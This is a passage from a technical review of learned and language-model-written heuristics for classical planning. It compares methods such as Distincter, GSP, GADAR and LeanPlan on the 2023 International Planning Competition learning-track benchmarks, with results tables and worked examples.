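A limited search found no study that trained a heuristic on one form of goal in a domain and tested it on another. DeepCubeAg solved new Rubik's Cube patterns, but these were sets of the same kind of facts about stickers it had trained on.

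The closest case is MOOSE, a planner that learns rules instead of a heuristic. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how MOOSE splits each training goal into single facts, finds an optimal plan for each fact in turn, and works backward through these plans to find which conditions mattered. If a robot has to bring a cake to a kitchen where there is also a dog, the last step gives the rule "if the robot is holding x in room y, and the goal is for x to be in y, put x down". The rule leaves out the dog because it does not affect the plan.

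To solve a new problem, MOOSE repeatedly applies a rule for one of the goal facts that is not yet true, preferring rules with the fewest actions left. It can therefore combine what it learned about single facts into a plan for a larger goal. This works only if the program can achieve the facts one at a time without getting stuck and has rules for every type of fact in the goal.

Ståhlberg and Geffner's Delivery results suggest that networks do not always learn to combine goals this way. Their networks typically learned to deliver one package, but the best ones solved only 11% or 12% of the tests with six to ten packages. These tests also used larger grids, so the extra goal facts may not fully explain the low scores.

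## Benchmark results on much larger problems

A network that has learned to stack 30 blocks may not be able to stack 500. In many studies, researchers test this on problems they generated themselves, choosing their own domains and sizes, so the results are hard to compare across studies. Since 2023, several groups have instead used the same 900 test problems from the learning track of the International Planning Competition.

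### The 2023 learning track

In earlier editions of the track, the training and test problems were usually of similar difficulty, as Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*. In 2023 the organizers provided about 100 easy training instances for each of ten domains and tested on 90 others: 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard. The hardest tests were far larger than anything in training:

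| Domain | Task | Largest training instance | Largest test instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | build towers of blocks | 29 objects | 488 objects |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches | 51 objects | 1,326 objects |
| Ferry | carry cars across water, one at a time | 25 objects | 1,461 objects |
| Floortile | paint a grid of tiles | 9 × 3 grid, 2 robots | 34 × 28 grid, 26 robots |
| Miconic | take passengers up and down in a lift | 21 objects | 681 objects |
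| Rovers | collect samples and images | 28 objects | 596 objects |
| Satellite | point instruments and take images | up to 10 satellites | up to 100 satellites |
| Sokoban | push boxes onto targets | 11 × 11 grid, 3 boxes | 99 × 99 grid, 79 boxes |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 28 objects | 833 objects |
| Transport | deliver packages by truck | 34 objects | 453 objects |

Plans grow too. The organizers' example plans for Ferry have at most 51 actions in training and up to 3,895 in the tests.

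Most of these domains have a simple strategy that works at any size. The slides on the track, *IPC 2023* by Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, describe one in a few steps for every domain except Sokoban. In Blocksworld, a program can take apart every tower that is out of place and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This always works, though the plan may be longer than necessary. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a program can learn such a strategy from small examples and still carry it out with hundreds of objects.

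According to the IPC 2023 website, entrants submitted their programs without seeing the domains, so they could not tune the programs to them. The organizers ran both the training and the tests. Each program had 24 hours to learn a domain, then 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per test on a single processor core. A solved test earned up to one point, depending on the length of the plan.

The winner, GOFAI, scored 508.5 out of 900. It learns which actions are likely to be useful and leaves out the rest. LAMA, which learns nothing and ran only for comparison, scored 517.6. Muninn, an entry based on relational graph neural networks, scored 226.3, but its designers had built it for graphics processors, which the organizers did not provide.

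A shared benchmark prevents a method from looking better because its tests were easier. For example, Gupta and colleagues trained on 4 to 7 blocks and tested on 9 to 17, where their best model solved half the problems. In the competition, even the easy Blocksworld instances have up to 30 blocks. Researchers who choose their own domains can also leave out the ones that don't suit their method. But the competition's domains are now public, so researchers in later studies can tune their methods to them.

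### Pruning symmetrical states

*Learning Efficiency Meets Symmetry Breaking* (Bai, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2025) describes Distincter, the first planner with a learned heuristic to solve more of the 900 tests than LAMA. Distincter uses a graph neural network to guide greedy best-first search and saves time by skipping states that differ only in the names of objects.

Distincter reduces the number of states it searches in two ways. Before it generates new states, it identifies which objects are interchangeable. If ten identical spanners lie in the same place, it considers picking up only one of them. It also rounds the output of the network's second-to-last layer, uses the result as a fingerprint for each state, and discards any state whose fingerprint matches an earlier one.

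Both shortcuts can discard states that matter. Suppose four blocks are on the table and the goal is to have a on b and c on d. Swapping a with c and b with d at the same time leaves the problem unchanged, so a and c are interchangeable, and so are b and d. If the domain has a single action for moving a block from the table onto another block, Distincter will treat "move a onto b" and "move a onto d" as equivalent, although only the first achieves part of the goal. The fingerprints have the same limits as colour refinement, so two different states can have the same fingerprint. Bai and colleagues saw no failures caused by the first shortcut, although it reduced coverage in Movie, an extra test domain, from 90 tests to 74.

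Distincter solved 589 of the 900 competition tests, compared with 563 for LAMA. Without either shortcut it solved 530, so its lead depends on pruning. The largest gain was in Childsnack, where the number of tests solved rose from 34 to 64. Its plans were also shorter, averaging 198 actions on the Blocksworld tests that both solved, compared with 390 for LAMA.

Some of the failures came from running out of memory and had little to do with the heuristic. Distincter first converts each problem into a list of individual facts and actions, which takes more than 8 GB of memory for some large problems. With enough memory, it can solve all 90 Ferry tests instead of 83.

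### Learning from its own searches

Distincter learns from example plans. Aichmüller and colleagues instead trained a network on data from its own searches. Their method, Generalized Search for Planning (GSP), uses a relational network to estimate Q(s,a), the number of actions needed to reach the goal from state s if the first one is a. Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a training instance.
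2. Run weighted A* on it for up to 60 seconds. At each step, the search takes the state and action with the lowest g(s) + 2·Q(s,a) from the queue.
3. Store the actions that the search tried. If it found a plan, also record L(s,a), the number of actions from that point to the end of the plan, for each action in it.
4. Train the network on a sample of the stored actions, then use the improved estimates in later searches.

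For an action that leads to state s′, the training target is

- 1 + min Q(s′,a′) over the next actions a′, if the action is not part of a plan the search has found;
- the smaller of L(s,a) and 1 + min Q(s′,a′), if it is part of one;
- a fixed high cost, if s′ is a dead end.

The network learns by reducing the squared difference between Q(s,a) and this target. (The paper uses rewards of −1 per action instead of costs, which reverses the signs.)

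In the delivery domain, suppose the robot is in A, the package is in B and the goal is "package in D". The search finds a seven-action plan in which the robot walks to C and back before picking up the package. If the network's estimates imply that moving to B first will take nine actions in total, the target is 7, the length of the plan found. If the estimates later fall to the correct value, the target becomes 5. A plan therefore sets an upper limit on the target but does not teach the network that a detour in the plan was necessary.

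GSP also adjusts how often it trains on each instance. It chooses most often from instances where it has found a plan but expanded more nodes than the plan has actions, because it can still learn from these. It chooses less often from instances where the search went straight to the goal, and least often from those it has not solved. The plan it finds for a solved instance is not necessarily the shortest.

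To test these components, Aichmüller and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained five networks per domain for each version. Averaging their results over the ten domains gives the following coverage when the network chooses actions without search:

| Version | Mean coverage |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 59.1% |
| No special target for dead ends | 57.8% |
| No preference among training instances | 53.9% |
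| No limit from plan lengths | 49.7% |

Removing plan lengths reduced coverage most in Spanner, from 97% to 36%. But results varied widely between runs. In Blocksworld, the complete method averaged 83% coverage with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

The type of search used in training also mattered. Aichmüller and colleagues trained a similar network with Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in the game-playing program AlphaZero. This method looks ahead from the current state instead of keeping one queue for the whole problem. The network trained this way averaged only 15% and solved nothing in six domains. They note that more computation or a better implementation might improve these results.

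### Coverage compared with LAMA

The next table gives the percentage of tests solved in each domain. GSP appears twice, once as a greedy policy and once with the same network guiding weighted A*. "Lifted relabelling" is Ståhlberg and Geffner's method, which learns from failed attempts by changing their goals. "Colour counts" is a linear model from Chen's study of colour-refinement features.

| Domain | GSP, greedy | GSP, weighted A* | Lifted relabelling | Colour counts | Distincter | LAMA |
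|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 79 | 98 | 73 | 98 | 61 |
| Childsnack | 41 | 29 | 40 | 52 | 71 | 40 |
| Ferry | 87 | 77 | 100 | 73 | 92 | 78 |
| Floortile | 20 | 28 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Miconic | 100 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Rovers | 24 | 11 | 32 | 50 | 47 | 79 |
| Satellite | 61 | 33 | 56 | 57 | 53 | 100 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 32 | 8 | 37 | 36 | 44 |
| Spanner | 100 | 27 | 97 | 71 | 100 | 33 |
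| Transport | 73 | 57 | 96 | 56 | 56 | 77 |
| Mean | 62.0 | 47.1 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |

On average, the greedy policy and LAMA solved almost the same share of tests, but they did well in different domains. The greedy policy solved every Spanner test, while LAMA solved a third. LAMA solved every Satellite test and 79% of Rovers tests, while the greedy policy solved 61% and 24%, respectively.

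The delete relaxation helps explain LAMA's difficulty in Spanner. The agent walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and each spanner breaks after one use. In the relaxed problem, a used spanner still works, so one is enough for all the nuts. Picking up more therefore doesn't lower an estimate such as h-FF, which LAMA uses, and the agent cannot go back for them once it reaches the nuts.

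A policy that picks up every spanner avoids this problem at any size. Training pushes GSP towards the shortest plans, which leave spare spanners behind, and Aichmüller and colleagues suggest that this made training in Spanner unstable. The final network still solved every test.

Rovers and Satellite are hard for all the learned methods in the table. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute this to the limits of colour refinement, which do not apply to LAMA.

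The means are too close to rank the methods because the tests were not run under equal conditions. GSP had up to an hour or 10,000 expansions per test, while Distincter had 30 minutes and 8 GB. The GSP results come from the best of five training runs, chosen on separate validation instances, whereas Distincter's are averages over three runs. Aichmüller and colleagues ran lifted relabelling and LAMA themselves but took the colour-count and Distincter figures from publications. LAMA's results also differ between studies. Bai and colleagues found that it solved 61 of the 90 Blocksworld tests, which is 68% rather than 61% and would raise its mean to 63.2%.

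### Why adding search can lower coverage

Coverage fell in eight of the ten domains when the same GSP network guided weighted A* instead of choosing actions directly, even though search can backtrack and correct a heuristic's mistakes. It dropped from 100% to 79% in Blocksworld and from 100% to 27% in Spanner. It rose only in Floortile and in Sokoban, where it went from 14% to 32%. Backtracking is especially valuable in Sokoban because one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

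Aichmüller and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the large tests have a huge number of actions. Weighted A* adds every available action in each new state to its queue, and the initial state of the hardest Childsnack test has 46,703,541 of them.

The other is that the network ranks the actions within a state better than it estimates distances across states. Suppose the goal is 100 actions away, and the network gives the best action a score of 50 and the next best a score of 52. Both scores are much too low, but their order is right. After the best action, the goal is 99 actions away, but the network gives the best available action a score of 58. A greedy policy compares only the actions available now, so it takes that action. Weighted A* also considers the action it passed over, which has a lower total (0 + 2 × 52 = 104) than the new one (1 + 2 × 58 = 117), so it goes back and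 tries the earlier action. If this happens often, the search spreads out instead of moving towards the goal.

On the training instances, the search eventually expanded about as many nodes as the plan had actions, so the scores were consistent enough to guide it almost directly to the goal. Aichmüller and colleagues report that on larger problems this consistency deteriorates faster than the ranking of actions within a state. They think the network's design contributes, because it evaluates all the actions in a state together but processes each state separately.

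The Spanner results suggest that the number of actions is not the whole explanation. Weighted A* solved only 24 of the 90 tests, so it failed at least six of the 30 easy ones, which have at most ten spanners. On tests that h-FF also solved with the same search algorithm, GSP expanded 981 nodes on average and h-FF expanded 64, although the plans had only 12 to 14 actions.

Aichmüller and colleagues selected the final networks by how well they did on validation instances without search, which may also have widened the gap. Networks chosen differently might have worked better with weighted A*. Comparing the network's estimates with true distances as problems grow would test calibration more directly.

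Despite these problems, the learned values guided weighted A* better than h-FF did on average. Under the same limits, GSP solved 47.1% of the tests and h-FF solved 38.6%, but each did better in five domains. On Blocksworld tests that both solved, GSP expanded 29 nodes on average and h-FF expanded 2,159. In Satellite, GSP expanded 234 and h-FF expanded 24. GSP more often ran out of time, while h-FF usually reached the expansion limit, so GSP might solve more tests with a faster network.

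### Puzzles of a fixed size

If the estimates become inconsistent because the problems are larger, search should help more when training and test problems are the same size. Aichmüller and colleagues also tested GSP on 1,000 instances each of three fixed-size puzzles:

| Puzzle | GSP, greedy | GSP, weighted A* |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 10 × 10 with four boxes | 681 | 1,000 |
| The Witness, 5 × 5 (drawing paths on a grid) | 667 | 1,000 |
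| 24-puzzle | 0 | 0 |

Search did help in Sokoban and The Witness, which supports the explanation. But both puzzles have dead ends, which make search useful at any size, and GSP could expand ten times as many nodes on them as on the competition tests.

In Sokoban, GSP expanded 207 nodes on average, compared with 1,050 for DeepCubeA. An earlier weighted A* method expanded 3,298, but it processed 32 nodes at a time, which inflates the count. When GSP also processed 32 nodes at a time, its average rose to 972.

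GSP failed completely on the 24-puzzle because it found no plans during training, so it could not anchor any estimate to the true distance to the goal. Two earlier methods that also learn from their own searches solved all 1,000 tests. They use faster networks built for one puzzle size and search for longer after each failure, whereas GSP's search limit is fixed. DeepCubeA avoids the problem of finding no plans by starting its training scrambles from the goal.

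PushWorld is a harder relative of Sokoban in which the objects have irregular shapes. After training on computer-generated levels, GSP solved all 200 test levels of the same kind with weighted A*, but only 93 with the greedy policy. On 63 harder, hand-designed levels, GSP solved 48 with weighted A* and five with the greedy policy, while LAMA solved 60. GSP expanded about one-thirtieth as many nodes as LAMA on these levels, but took 576 seconds on average, compared with 41 for LAMA. Aichmüller and colleagues had excluded five other hand-designed levels because they use a relation that never appeared in training.

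In Delivery, lifted relabelling had solved only 12% of Ståhlberg and Geffner's tests. GSP's greedy policy solved 93% of them, while weighted A* with the same network solved 42%. Both GSP figures may be too high, because Aichmüller and colleagues used some of the test instances to choose the final network.

### Newer results

Also in 2026, Aichmüller and colleagues, a team that included two of GSP's developers, reported a new best result on the competition tests, well above LAMA's. They used the lookahead policies described earlier, in which the network scores all the candidate states together and so can compare them directly.

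Finding the shortest plans at these sizes is much harder. *LeanPlan* (2026) uses A* with admissible heuristics written by a language model. It solved 53 of the 595 tests that have more objects than any training instance in their domain.

The highest coverage so far comes from policies that do not estimate distances. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, had a language model write a set of rules for each domain. Their program solved 850 of the 900 tests, compared with 562 for LAMA and 630 for Levitron, the strongest classical planner they tested. It solved all 810 tests outside Sokoban without backtracking. Unlike the entrants in 2023, the language model could see the domains and the code that generates their instances, not just example problems.

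Sokoban remains difficult even for this method. The method's rules mark where the program may have to go back and try another option, but the program solved only 40 of the 90 tests, one fewer than LAMA. Such rules can produce only plans whose length grows polynomially with the number of objects. Drexler and colleagues show that they therefore cannot solve every Sokoban level unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers doubt.

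## Learned heuristics across domains, and language models that write heuristics

A relational network can accept new goals and extra objects, but its weights are tied to the relations of one domain. A network trained on Blocksworld has no weights for "the passenger is in the lift", so Miconic needs a new network. The same h-FF code works in both domains because it computes its estimates from the action descriptions. In the terms of the alignment debate, h-FF is a hand-written heuristic generator. Researchers have tried to train such generators, first with networks that take the actions as input and more recently with language models that write heuristics as programs.

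### A sliding puzzle with changing moves

The simplest way to change a domain is to keep the states and alter only the moves. *Towards Learning Foundation Models for Heuristic Functions to Solve Pathfinding Problems* (Khandelwal, Sheth and Agostinelli, 2024) adapts DeepCubeA to this case. Its version of the 15-puzzle has eight possible moves, four straight and four diagonal, and a generator randomly picks which of them each square allows. This gives 2⁹⁶ possible sets of rules. The network receives the state and a list of the allowed moves, and every training example uses a newly generated set of rules.

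On 500 unseen sets of rules, the network's estimates had a concordance of 0.99 with the true distances, where 1 is perfect agreement. A network trained without the list of moves reached only 0.74. On the ordinary 24-puzzle, the first network's solutions were about 3.7% longer than those of DeepCubeA, which was trained on that puzzle's rules alone, with ten times as many examples.

This network does not take the goal as an input, because every puzzle has the same goal state. It can therefore handle new moves but not new goals, the reverse of DeepCubeAg. The network also cannot accept a ninth kind of move, because its list of moves has a fixed length.

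### Networks that read the action schemas

A heuristic that accepts arbitrary actions needs a more flexible description of them. *Towards learning domain-independent planning heuristics* (2017) proposed training on data from several unrelated domains, when learned heuristics were specific to one. STRIPS-HGN (2020) represents each action as a link from its preconditions to the facts it adds. Its features leave out the names of relations, so the same network can run in a domain it has never seen. GOOSE (2024) also has a version that takes the action schemas as input and trains one heuristic on many domains. However, this version uses the compact graph, which doesn't allow a network to imitate h-add, and GOOSE did worst when tested on unseen domains.

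In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) present a network that chooses actions directly instead of estimating distances. They argue that distances have no common scale across domains, and that ranking the actions available in one state does not require one.

GADAR's input is a graph of the objects, the current facts, the goal facts and the action schemas. It describes each relation by its role: which schemas require it, add it or delete it. Three additions help the network use this description:

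- Binding links connect an object to the preconditions it satisfies in an applicable action.
- Chain links connect an effect of one schema to a precondition of another that it makes true or false.
- Goal labels give a schema 0 if it adds a relation in the goal, 1 if it produces something that a schema labelled 0 needs, and so on up to "3 or more".

Suppose the delivery domain has separate relations for the robot's room and the package's room. For the goal "package in D", putting down the package gets the label 0. Picking up and moving both get 1, because the robot must be holding the package and be in D to put it down there. If the goal changes to "robot in A", moving gets 0, and no chain leads to it from the other two actions. Changing the goal changes the labels but not the weights. Picking up and putting down a package form the same chain as boarding and leaving a lift, so training in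 one domain might help in the other.

Mangannavar and colleagues tested this on eight domains by training on seven and holding out the eighth. They trained on LAMA's plans for small instances and tested on instances up to ten times larger. The policy had 500 steps to reach the goal. The table gives the percentage of test instances solved.

| Domain | Random applicable actions | GADAR, domain held out | GADAR, domain in training |
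|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.2 | 23.0 | 74.6 |
| Gripper | 0.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 |
| Miconic | 1.1 | 19.0 | 61.9 |
| Visitall | 6.0 | 68.0 | 81.1 |
| Grid | 0.0 | 12.1 | 94.6 |
| Logistics | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Spanner | 13.8 | 29.2 | 47.9 |
| Rovers | 5.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| Mean | 3.3 | 22.6 | 58.3 |

GADAR beat random choice in every held-out domain, so some of what it learned transferred. But Visitall accounts for much of the average, and the mean for the other seven domains is 16.1%. The policy solved only 0.6% of problems without the chain links, the goal labels and a related set of links for the effects of applicable actions. A control network that identified relations by name solved no problems in the held-out domains.

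Sharing one network among domains cost little on average. Networks trained on a single domain solved 59.3%, one point more than those trained on seven. Logistics and Rovers went badly even when they were in the training data. (The higher scores when they were held out may partly reflect a different rule for choosing which training epoch to test.)

Ignoring names puts GADAR at a disadvantage in Logistics. Loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same structure, so the network may be unable to identify the one a plan needs. The control network, which uses names, solved 18.6% of the Logistics tests when the domain was in its training data.

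### Programs written by a language model

A language model can make use of names, because it has read a great deal of text about trucks and aeroplanes. It can also write a heuristic as ordinary code, which a planner then runs without calling the model again. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, do this once per domain:

1. The prompt contains the domain description, the smallest and largest training problems, example heuristics from two other domains, relevant parts of the planner's code and a checklist.
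2. The model writes 25 candidate heuristics in Python, each independently of the others.
3. A planner runs greedy best-first search with each candidate on the training problems.
4. The candidate that solves the most problems becomes the heuristic for every test problem in the domain.

The resulting programs solved many more unseen problems than the standard domain-independent heuristics and were competitive with the strongest learned heuristics. They also did better than language models asked to write the plan directly, especially models that do not reason at length before answering.

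In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) repeated the method with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 900 tests from the 2023 competition. It solved 573 (63.7%), compared with 298 for h-FF in the same Python planner. This is slightly below Distincter's 65.5%, but Distincter had 30 minutes per test instead of five.

### Reading the goal or writing it in

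These programs have to take the goal as an input, because one program serves a whole domain and each problem has its own goal. The heuristic that *LeanPlan* uses for Miconic shows how this works. In simplified form:

```
prepare(task):                      # once per problem
    for each passenger the goal says to serve:
        record the passenger's origin and destination

estimate(state):                    # in every state
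    waiting = recorded passengers not yet picked up
    riding  = recorded passengers in the lift
    floors  = origins of waiting passengers, and
              destinations of waiting and riding passengers,
              without repeats or the lift's current floor
    return 2 × |waiting| + |riding| + |floors|
```

If the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. This is correct because the trip takes four actions: the lift moves, the passenger boards, the lift moves again and the passenger leaves. If the destination changes to floor 4, the planner runs `prepare` again and the code stays the same.

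However, the program hard-codes the form of the goal. It checks only for passengers to serve, so it would return 0 in every state for the goal "lift on floor 3". h-FF would handle that goal without any change. The program is therefore a goal-conditioned heuristic only for the kind of goal its domain normally has, and a different kind would require a new program.

A program for a single problem can be more specific still. For the same passenger, it could be:

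```
estimate(state):
    if the passenger is on floor 3: return 0
    if the passenger is in the lift:
        return 1, plus 1 if the lift is not on floor 3
    return 3, plus 1 if the lift is not on floor 2
```

This is exact for the original goal, but if the destination changed, the lift would go to the wrong floor because the number 3 is fixed in the code.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2025) compares the two approaches. Its planner works with Rust code that generates successor states and tests for the goal, so it can handle problems awkward to express in planning languages, such as a version of Pac-Man. The language model received only this code in one condition, and also the problem's initial state and goal in the other. The extra information can help the model identify which parts of the problem matter, or aim the heuristic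 at one obvious goal state.

With heuristics written by GPT-4.1, the planner solved 281 of 400 problems when the prompt left out the particular problem and 259 when it was included. Including the problem raised coverage from 4 to 14 out of 20 in one counting domain but lowered it from 20 to 3 in a trading domain. It also raised the share of programs that failed to compile from 30% to 43%. About half of the programs that compiled led to a solution in each condition. Tuisov and colleagues suggest that stronger models might make better use of the extra information, but a heuristic for one problem would need to be considerably better to justify calling a language model for every new goal.

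### Repairing the programs

Choosing the best of 25 programs gives the language model no information about why the others failed. Pereira and colleagues instead look for a specific mistake and report it to the model. They want a "direct" heuristic, meaning that if the planner starts at the initial state and keeps moving to any state with a lower estimate, it always has another such move until it reaches the goal. Hill climbing, which moves to a better neighbour and never backtracks, then cannot get stuck.

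A checker follows every improving path on the training problems. If it finds a state with no improving move, it stops and gives the model that state and the estimates for it and its successors. The model then writes a new program, up to ten times.

In one Blocksworld problem, b1 is on b2 and b3 is on b4, and the goal is to swap b1 and b3. The model's first program counts two actions for each misplaced block, which gives 4. Picking up either block raises the estimate to 5, because only then does the program add a penalty for the other block being in the way. Hill climbing would therefore stop at the start. The repaired program detects from the start that each block is in the other's way. It estimates 6 at the start, which is the length of the shortest plan, and 5 after the first action.

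The table gives the number of competition tests solved, averaged over three runs for the last two rows:

| Heuristic | Greedy best-first search | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| h-FF | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 programs | 573 | 430 |
| Repaired using only search results | 572.7 | 412.3 |
| Repaired using specific mistakes | not reported | 623.3 |

The third row shows results for the same repair process when the model was told only which problem its program had failed to solve and how many states the search had expanded. The comparison suggests that hill climbing worked because the model was told its specific mistakes, and not just because it made repeated attempts. The method also needed an average of 3.4 programs per domain instead of 25, and checking them took about 11 minutes instead of 206 processor-hours.

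In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing got stuck only once. The other failures were timeouts. Low search effort does not necessarily mean little total computation, since a Python heuristic can do long calculations in each state.

### Proving the programs admissible

None of these programs guarantees a shortest plan. *LeanPlan* has the language model write each heuristic in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The model must prove that its heuristic is 0 in every goal state and consistent, meaning that no action lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost. The estimate at the start of any plan is then at most the plan's cost, so the heuristic is admissible. The proof covers problems of every size that meet certain conditions, which the planner checks first. In Blocksworld, for example, one condition might be that no block has two others directly on top of it.

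With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the method produced a heuristic and a valid proof for all 13 domains tested. Each domain took about 70 minutes and $17 on average. The comparison was with Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that needs no training:

| Tests | *LeanPlan* | Scorpion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 competition, ten domains (900) | 281 | 221 |
| Three new domains (270) | 67 | 51 |

The Spanner domain accounts for 42 of the 60 extra competition tests, because the heuristic detects when too few spanners are left. Of the competition tests larger than any in training, the generated heuristics solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13. Scorpion was still ahead in four of the ten competition domains.

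### One program for every domain

A language model can also write a heuristic that is not tied to a domain at all. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had three models repeatedly rewrite C++ heuristics and kept the versions that did best on 100 training problems from ten domains. They started some runs from h-FF and others from a heuristic that gives no guidance. One of the simpler results works like this:

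```
h = 0
for each variable v in the goal:
    d = steps v needs to reach its goal value,
        ignoring the other variables
    if there is no way to reach it: return "dead end"
    h = h + d × (1 + number of variables v depends on)
    h = h + unmet preconditions of v's next action
return h
```

In the delivery domain, with the robot in A and the package in B, the heuristic gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 for the goal "package in D" and 3 × 1 + 0 = 3 for the goal "robot in D". Both values happen to be correct. The distances d effectively come from one-variable pattern databases, but the program chooses the variables from the goal and rebuilds the tables itself.

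The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 tests in eight unseen domains, compared with 352 for h-add and 350 for h-FF. This small lead probably overstates the improvement, because Gestrin and Seipp chose the heuristic from many runs partly by its test score. The heuristic is a version of h-FF that adds penalties when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same variable and when goals are not yet true. Gestrin and Seipp did not show the models h-FF in the run that produced it, and they conclude that the models had memorized the algorithm.

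Of these results, this one comes closest to an automatically produced heuristic generator, since the program accepts new goals and new domains without retraining. But much of its design came from h-FF, which people had invented 25 years earlier.

### Familiar domains and familiar names

Memorization is a greater concern for heuristics written for one domain. Blocksworld and Sokoban appear in textbooks, and the competition's domains have been public since 2023. A language model could reproduce a known strategy instead of deriving one from the domain description. The heuristic would be just as useful in Blocksworld, but its success there would be weak evidence that the method works in a new domain.

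Pereira and colleagues cite earlier studies that used renamed symbols and domains absent from the training text, but they did not run such tests on their own programs. Their results therefore do not show whether the programs came from recall or from reasoning about the domain.

The most direct evidence on whether the model merely recalls memorized heuristics comes from three domains in the *LeanPlan* experiments that were not public beforehand. The tasks are to align coupled wheels in a model of the solar system, move water between cisterns, and arrange qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, so that they can interact. With the generated heuristics, the planner solved 67 tests in these domains, compared with 8 without guidance. The model could not have memorized heuristics for these exact domains, so it must have adapted more general knowledge.

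However, qubit routing is an established problem in quantum computing, so the model may have known methods for it even though the planning domain was new. Qubit routing also accounts for nearly all of the lead over Scorpion. The model's heuristics solved 22 tests there and Scorpion solved 7, while in the other two domains together they solved 45 and Scorpion solved 44. The evidence that language models can write useful heuristics for unfamiliar domains is therefore stronger than the evidence that these heuristics beat a good general planner in such domains.

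Testing on new domains also does not show how much the model relies on descriptive names. In Tuisov and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1's heuristics solved 1 of 20 problems in Pathways and 3 of 20 in Settlers, while Metric-FF, a conventional planner, solved 13 and 6. They suspect that unhelpful names and obscure goals explain the poor results, but they did not test this by renaming the symbols. Renaming every symbol in a new domain would show how well the model can work from the structure of the actions alone, as GADAR has to.
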